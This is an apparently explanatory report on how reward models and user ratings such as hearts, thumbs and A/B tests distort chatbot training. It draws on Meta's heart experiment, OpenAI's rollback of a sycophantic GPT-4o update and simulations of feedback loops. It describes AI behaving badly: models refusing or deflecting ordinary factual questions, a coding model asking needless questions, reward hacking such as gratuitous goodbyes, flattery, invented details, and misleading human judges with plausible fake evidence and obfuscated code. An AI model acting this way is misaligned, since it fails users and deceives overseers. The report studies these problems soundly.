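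A flawed score lowers quality only if its errors favour particular kinds of bad answer, especially among the answers with the highest scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward is too high by the same amount for every answer, the ranking is unchanged and choosing the top answer does no harm. Random error also does fairly little harm. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus independent noise of the same size, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality.

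Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT‑4 preferred the chatbot's answers. Quality again rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

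### Newer tests

How far a developer can safely push depends on how much feedback the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is how much answers vary in quality and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), more optimisation can't raise the limit, and the developer risks chasing errors in the score. The logarithm means that extra feedback helps slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

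The researchers tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality of each answer. The predicted dependence on *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, and about 95% when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They chose among ready-made answers and did not retrain a chatbot, so the formula still needs testing in full RLHF.

A more serious limitation for user feedback is that, in both this experiment and that of Gao and colleagues, the model that supplies the labels also defines true quality. The labels therefore contain no shared bias, which collecting more ratings can't remove.

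A more accurate reward model isn't always better for training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models which reason before scoring do better on test comparisons, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a chatbot is trained to maximise their scores.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain in a training score is not matched by a gain in true quality. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models built from the same two families, and used two larger reward models to define true quality. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score was not matched by a gain in true quality. True quality mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers credit to the penalty on divergence. In a run with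 a weaker penalty, it fell further from its peak.

The average stayed stable, but reliability changed greatly. The researchers asked the models about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels, and also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. Before this training, the models invented details for 83% to 95% of the fictitious items. Training against the Qwen reward model, which favoured confident details, raised that to between 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama reward model lowered it to between 17% and 30%, but those models left 67% to 98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer. One model's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

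Sycophancy didn't increase in this experiment. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave about the same score whether or not the chatbot agreed, even though true quality was much lower when it did. Wang and colleagues conclude that training leaves faults that don't affect the reward roughly as they were and increases the ones that earn extra reward.

The true quality of answers can also fall sharply during training. A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the reward rose.

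### Errors that are harder to spot

These experiments used models as judges, so they don't show whether training can also make mistakes more convincing to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people who judged answers about long stories and 10 students who judged computer programs. Judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

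For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students mostly used simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
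|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness, but the trained story models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model produced tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not being careless.

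In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When they reran the original set-up, the chatbot gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

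The researchers then repeated the experiment for the Chatbot Arena reward model with a newer chatbot, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer chatbot but went back to the shortened stories, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut short the text of about a third of the programming problems.

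Wen and colleagues said that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often can't check a long source either. That is a reasonable point about the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot couldn't see the story. Without the story, the chatbot had no way to find the right answer, so it could improve its score only by being more persuasive.

The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about the narrower case where neither the chatbot nor its judge has the information needed to tell whether an answer is correct. Something close to this can happen when a user asks about a long report without reading it. The user can judge only how the answer sounds, and the chatbot may have seen only part of the report.

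### When a small bias stays small

Some sycophancy is present before RLHF begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from before any fine-tuning to release. Even the earliest versions shifted towards a claim about the answer when the prompt included one, and they shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The habit of abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the earliest versions but present in every fine-tuned one, including those that had been trained only to imitate example answers and not yet on people's preferences. Optimising a biased reward can strengthen either habit, but it can't be the only source.

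A bias can also stay small because the reward barely favours it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an AI judge instructions based on values that seemed likely to make it reward agreement, but the resulting rise was only about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random produced some rises and some falls.

A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the damage. With *β* = 1, the probability of the wrong answer in the first example rises only from 30% to 34%. But the penalty limits improvements too, so a correct answer with the same lead in reward would gain just as little.

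Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears if the starting model is confident in the right answer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. How confident it has to be depends on *β*. If *β* is 0.05, an agreeable answer that starts with a probability of 2% can still reach 53%, but one that starts at 0.01% reaches only about 0.5%.

Stopping training early helps when the first gains in the score reflect real improvement more than later ones do. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, 7% of the gain did not reflect real improvement after 50 steps, compared with 39% after 600. But the legal model was already losing accuracy by step 45, while its reward was rising. Developers therefore need a measure of quality other than the reward to know when to stop.

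The most reliable protection is a reward based on whether the answer is correct. When Wen and colleagues trained their models this way, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. But the check must be thorough. They also checked their programming model's code automatically, but with only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

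## What happened when thumbs and hearts became training rewards?

Meta and OpenAI have each trained a widely used chatbot to win its users' approval and published the results. Meta ran a controlled experiment with heart reactions, comparing three versions of a model that differed only in how much the hearts counted in training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that unintentionally made it flatter people so much that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had changed several other things in that update besides its use of ratings, so it is harder to say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

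### Training for hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. About one answer in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward.

The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which new users would stay. When a person's heart rate on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. A thumbs-up rate 10 points higher was associated with 5% higher odds, and a thumbs-down rate 10 points higher with 7% lower odds. These figures control for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. Even so, people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and stay, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

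The researchers trained the reward model on a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the surrounding conversation. Only 0.1% of answers get a heart, so they raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the training data. They treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, even though many good answers don't get one.

This crude method predicted hearts well. Given one new answer with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in A/B tests in how often users gave hearts. But nobody had trained those ten versions directly for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score would predict hearts once a chatbot was trained to raise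 it.

The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to be useful only for improving the chatbot's tone or style.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both built from annotators' judgments. The baseline version gave hearts no weight, the moderate version gave them a weight of 0.1, and the aggressive version gave them 0.3. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

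| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training for hearts earned more of them, but they remained rare. In a million answers, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280.

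The moderate version's 9.7% gain is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.034 by treating every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users, rather than individual prompts, to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. If this clustering raises the variance by 17% or more, the gain is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The aggressive version's gain would still be significant if the variance were eight times as large.

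### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, most often when the prompt was unclear. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!", then responded to more gibberish in much the same way. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but in one of their examples it responds to a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

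People often give a heart to close a conversation that has gone well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users were presumably grateful for the earlier help, but they attached the heart to the goodbye. The reward model learned that farewells predict hearts, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not it had helped.

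The goodbyes are the most striking result, but they can't explain much of the aggressive version's 28% gain in hearts. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at double the average rate, as farewells had in the training data, raising their share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts.

Most of the gain probably came from a change in tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The baseline offered to listen to someone having a bad day and asked what was on their mind. The moderate version added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement.

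Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their answers, which would leave people who needed to clarify a request to Meta AI worse off. Cursor's coding model instead learned to ask needless questions to avoid risky edits. In each case, the model learned the behaviour its own reward favoured.

### What the hearts cost

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. But the helpfulness reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, so differences between scores can be converted into preference rates. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline's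 about 52% of the time. By this measure, the moderate version lost very little helpfulness, while the aggressive version's loss was modest for any one answer but would add up over millions of them.

The researchers expected a conflict with safety, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse. They tried filtering unsafe examples out of the data, but this barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. It did so only partly, and unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point in both heart-trained versions. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't raise the rate further. The researchers give no margin of error for these figures.

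Some of the damage may have come from the other rewards losing influence. Helpfulness carried 70% of the total weight in the baseline but only 54% in the aggressive version. Han and colleagues explain the trade-off by saying that training can change the model only so much, so the more it changes to earn hearts, the less it can change to improve helpfulness and safety.

They did not report how accurate the three versions were on factual questions. With a reward that is no higher for true answers than for false ones, accuracy might stay the same, or it might fall as the other rewards lose influence. The experiment therefore shows that training on hearts can make a chatbot somewhat less helpful and more likely to end a conversation for no reason, but not whether it makes the chatbot wrong more often.

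Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version and suggested that a future system could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Such a rule should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. In Meta's later work on AI characters, Nie and colleagues tried "love" reactions again but did not keep them.

### OpenAI's update, from rollout to rollback

OpenAI had signs of a problem before its April update. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began to get puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

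For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT‑4o and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. They tried these on some users, who preferred the answers from the version called HH internally and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

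The company watched the early reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

Users therefore helped create the problem and also exposed it. The people in the A/B test had mostly liked the update, while the most vocal users hated it within hours. One possible reason is that people in a test see only their own conversations. Someone who hears that their idea is brilliant may be pleased, but once thousands of people post their chats online, anyone can see that the chatbot tells everybody the same thing.

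The rollback did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, which was released in late March and called GG. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it.

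Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. Individual cases also don't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, but they do show why flattery can be harmful when people ask a chatbot for personal advice. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to this use, which had been less common a year earlier.

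### What each check showed

OpenAI did monitor the update before its release. The company described four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidates |
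| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how often people used ChatGPT | Users liked it |

None of the fixed tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research wasn't yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed OpenAI openly admitting that it hadn't tested for sycophancy and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. A test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

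The safety tests mainly checked for harm that a malicious user might cause with the model's help. An ordinary user who gets too much praise isn't malicious and hasn't asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI also had some tests for false statements and deception, but mostly used them to track progress rather than to stop a release.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though accounts differ on how close. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result.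 In either case, people inside the company had doubts before the release.

The A/B test could not settle those doubts, because it measured much the same approval that the model had been trained to get. The company also used the test to choose among several candidate models. Picking the version that people liked most and returned to most often also selects for approval, much like picking the answer with the highest reward.

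OpenAI released an update with good metrics even though some testers felt uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers. The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because every update changes a chatbot's tone and some testers will dislike any change. But the hands-on testing was the only check on how the model treated people that didn't measure how much they liked it.

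### Were the ratings to blame?

OpenAI says several changes combined to make the model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes also weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This could have mattered even if the ratings were only slightly biased, because a modest shift in the relative weights of two conflicting rewards can determine which has more effect on the model's behavior.

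OpenAI calls this an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". The update also made more use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory is a plausible contributor, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed without justification more often when a description of the user came directly before the question. OpenAI does not explain how fresher data might have encouraged flattery.

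Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from teams at OpenAI, who examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This supports the case against the ratings, but the reporters don't describe the teams' evidence.

If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have made the March version sycophantic, so something else must have contributed. But it isn't clear how new the reward was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and says that this time the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May calls the thumbs data an additional reward signal that the update introduced. Earlier versions may have learned from ratings in some other way, for example through the choice of training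 examples.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote its 2022 paper on RLHF, understood the longer account to mean that OpenAI was using thumbs data as a reward for the first time. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Willison was surprised that the company had waited so long, since it had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

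OpenAI could have tested how much each change contributed by retraining the full update several times, leaving out one change each time. If most of the flattery disappeared without the thumbs reward but remained without the memory changes or the fresher data, the ratings would clearly be the main cause. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Its engineers usually test changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. But those tests didn't measure sycophancy, and they could have missed a fault that appears only when the changes are combined.

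In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues changed only the weight on users' approval, and the chatbot became more effusive, so a similar reward plausibly had a similar effect at OpenAI. But they trained on hearts rather than thumbs, and they didn't test whether the chatbot agreed with false claims or praised bad ideas. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's flattery, but it doesn't show that they were the only cause or how much they contributed.

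A year later, OpenAI published a much more thorough investigation of a different fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT‑5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT. Engineers noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They then compared answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured the answers with creatures in them.

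They also tracked the habit during training and saw it grow by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers with the prompt had earned that reward. OpenAI had designed the reward itself, so users' ratings didn't cause the habit. But OpenAI did compare how the reward scored answers with and without the fault, and its account of the thumbs data lacks that kind of evidence. The comparison may have been easier to make here because a program can count mentions of goblins more readily than it can judge whether praise is deserved.

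Other commentators thought the problem was more fundamental than one badly weighted reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as winning approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge answers, without improving the answers. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the reward should never come from users, because a model that cheats on user metrics learns to manipulate people, whereas one that cheats on a maths test gives unsound answers. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem that would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

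Shear's rule would also exclude cases where learning from users has worked, such as the Cornell game, in which players could see whether the model had picked the right shapes. OpenAI defended its new signal by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a reasonable argument for learning from complaints, but it gives little support for rewarding a chatbot for praise.

### Ratings at OpenAI since 2025

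After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of each update. It said it would revise how it collected and used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

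In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" but did not explain the change. It said it was developing better measures of whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, beyond their immediate reaction to an answer. It also continued to track whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them.

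Tracking return visits is a doubtful safeguard against flattery, because people came back to HH more often too. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, but the result still means a company can't assume frequent use is good for its users.

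User feedback also gained a new role in August 2025, when GPT‑5 came out and ChatGPT began using a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. At least one of those signals, correctness, doesn't depend on what users like. None of these documents states how much weight users' ratings carry in training the models themselves.

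OpenAI changed its approach to sycophancy more visibly. It had adjusted GPT‑4o's system prompt after the rollback, but it considered prompts less effective than training. For GPT‑5, it graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT‑4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT‑5 0.052, and the version that reasons before it answers 0.040.

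We'd expect some of that improvement from a model trained to lower a sycophancy score, so the results with real users are more informative. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT‑4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI gives only these relative figures, so we can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. Still, the drop suggests that a company can greatly reduce sycophancy by measuring it directly and training against it.

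Many users disliked the result. Some found GPT‑5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" in response to feedback, with small touches such as "Good question". According to the announcement, which a user quotes in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's developer forum, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had no such test to run in April.

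Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction as the complaints. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A developer that trains on a sycophancy score can still bring back some of the flattery if it judges each change by whether people return.

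OpenAI has since widened its tests. In November 2025 it added emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to the standard safety review for GPT‑5.1. By May 2026, when it released GPT‑5.5 Instant, it was also testing models in long conversations with simulated users, because some problems emerge only after many exchanges. GPT‑5.5 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the earlier model, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

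OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the newest check, which removes an old model's answer from a recent real conversation and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method doesn't rely on users' approval, so it could reveal a fault that people enjoy, but only if OpenAI looks for that fault. The examples OpenAI gives are lying about tools, disallowed sexual content and passing off a calculation as a web search. The simulation also produces just one new answer per conversation, whereas a user may need weeks to discover that a chatbot agrees with everything they say.

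## Do errors compound when a model learns from users round after round?

Companies repeatedly train their chatbots on new feedback, and each round of feedback responds to answers that the previous round helped shape. A small error could therefore grow with every version, or later rounds could correct it. Researchers have seen both in simulations. Nothing published so far shows a commercial chatbot becoming steadily less reliable in this way, although OpenAI has described a mostly harmless verbal habit that grew over several releases.

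### When a loop settles and when it runs away

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's answers shape the feedback that developers next train it on. A simple equation, meant only as an illustration, shows how such a loop can behave:

$$\text{next bias} = g \times \text{present bias} + \text{new error}$$

The bias could be, for example, the number of percentage points by which a chatbot agrees with its users too often. Each round of feedback adds a new error, and a share *g* of the present bias carries over into the next version. The bias settles at the new error divided by 1 − *g* if *g* is below 1, and keeps growing if *g* is 1 or more. The table starts from no bias and adds a new error of 2 in every round.

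| *g* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 13.0 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 10.0 | 20.0 | Grows by 2 each round |
| 1.1 | 2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | Grows faster and faster |

Early on, a loop that will settle looks much like one that won't. After two rounds the bias is 3.8 if *g* is 0.9 and 4.2 if *g* is 1.1, and a company would struggle to measure that difference. A loop that settles can still do a lot of harm, since with *g* at 0.9 the final bias is ten times what a single round adds. The equation works only while the bias is fairly small, because a chatbot can't agree with its users more than 100% of the time.

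Developers can lower *g* by using more training data that the chatbot didn't influence, or by correcting faults between versions. If they remove a fifth of the bias from each new version, a loop with *g* at 1.1 behaves like one with *g* at 0.88, and the bias settles at about 13. Training that exaggerates the patterns in its data, as RLHF can, raises *g*.

### Recommendations, loans and photo tags

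Before researchers worried about such loops in chatbots, they worried about them in recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees. The system shows people what they have clicked on before, they click on what it shows them, and the next version learns from those clicks. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) gives conditions under which a user's interests drift to extremes. A very accurate recommender often speeds up this drift, presumably because it keeps offering people more of what they already like. The best remedies in the analysis were showing some items at random and continually adding new ones.

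*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank expects a customer to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes a default more likely. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

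Once the model settles, further retraining doesn't change it, but it may still be bad. The bank could end up correctly predicting defaults that its own interest rates help to cause. Similarly, a chatbot's ratings might stop changing its behavior because the users who disliked its flattery have left.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a case that matches the loop equation closely. People post photos online, some with tags they wrote themselves and some with tags from a model, and the developer trains the next model on all of them. If training never adds more than a certain amount to the bias already in the data, the total bias can't exceed that amount multiplied by

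$$\frac{m + k}{m}$$

where *m* is the number of new photos that people tag in each round and *k* is the number that the model tags. This is the long-run value in the loop equation when *g* is the model's share of the new tags. If the model supplies half of them, the bias can reach twice what one round adds, and if it supplies 90%, ten times.

How much bias each round adds depends on how the model picks its answers. Suppose photos show healthcare workers who could be nurses or doctors, and two thirds of the existing tags are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely tag will tag everyone as a nurse, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. A model that picks tags at random in the proportions it has learned will keep the same mix. Taori and Hashimoto saw the same difference when a language model learned from its own text. Toxic language and repetition increased, but much less when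 the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely sequence. RLHF makes a chatbot less like the random tagger because it favours the highest-scoring answers.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt assumes that outcomes depend partly on the current model and partly on something the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video. In a slightly simplified notation, each retraining gives

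$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + g\,f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

where *f_t* is the current model's predictions, *s* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and *δ* is a penalty that the developer puts on large predictions. The carry-over is now *g*/(1 + *δ*), so a large enough penalty can always bring it below 1. The predictions then settle at the wrong scale, but they rank things in the right order. If 90% of what makes people click is where a site displays an item and 10% is the item's quality, retraining will eventually rank items by quality. It will be slow, though. Without a penalty, the initial error shrinks by 10% per round and takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

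Chatbot users' fondness for agreement may not depend on the model either. If users enjoy flattery from any chatbot, that preference is part of *s*, and retraining will converge on it just as it converges on quality. Hardt's result protects only against errors that a model introduces and then learns from, not those that users bring to every round.

### Where each round begins

RLHF penalises a chatbot for moving away from a reference version, and the choice of reference affects whether errors compound. In the earlier example, an agreeable wrong answer starts at 30% and leads the correct one by 0.2 in reward. With a strong penalty (*β* = 1), one round of training raises its share to 34%. If the developer then uses each new model as the reference for the next round, the share reaches 76% after ten rounds, the same as after a single round with a tenth of the penalty. If every round starts again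 from the original model and the reward stays the same, the share never rises above 34%.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests this kind of choice on a controlled benchmark, with updated feedback in each round. Over-optimisation tended to shrink over the rounds as the reward models came closer to people's true preferences, though the gains also got smaller. Restarting from the base model each round was robust but left less room for optimisation. Models that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

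Fresh feedback helps because people judge the answers that exploited the last reward model. It corrects that model's mistakes only if people judge those answers well. If most people in every round prefer answers that agree with them, the new feedback will repeat the old error.

### A year of nightly training

Most experiments on learning from feedback last one or a few rounds. Kongsilp followed small models through up to 365 rounds, one for each night of a simulated year. The main experiments used a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

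Each day the model tried to fill 30 requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, the system trained a small set of extra weights on those attempts and on ones from recent days, while the base model stayed fixed. The model regularly took an exam of 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. Kongsilp calls each run a "life" and completed 127, including some on a customer-service test.

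The first experiment compared five arrangements, with four or five lives each.

| Who judged the attempts | Average score on day 7 | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own record of the true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | – | 42 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 45 | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | – | 14 |

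The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then lost most of their gains. All nine of these lives scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. With so few lives, their average score of 27 isn't reliably better than the 14 for no learning.

Kongsilp then ran five more lives for a year, with the model judging itself after hearing the user. Their average score rose from 15 to 52 in about six days but fell back to its starting level by the end of the second week. After a year it was 5, and three of the lives scored zero. A life run alongside them that learned from the true outcome scored 61 on the last day. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the extra weights, some meant to protect earlier learning, but scores had fallen by day 14 with all four.

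A plausible explanation is that a model which accepts its own failures learns to fail, and then has fewer good attempts to learn from the next day. Failures made up 17% to 47% of what the self-judging models learned from. But the lives that accepted more failures didn't clearly end up worse than the other self-judging lives, so there may be another cause.

### One bad night

In the next experiments, the model no longer judged itself. A separate judge model read only the user's request and reaction, and it stayed fixed throughout each life so that nothing the shopping model learned could corrupt it. With the first version of this judge and users who reacted plainly, the shopping model kept its gains and averaged 40 across lives on day 14.

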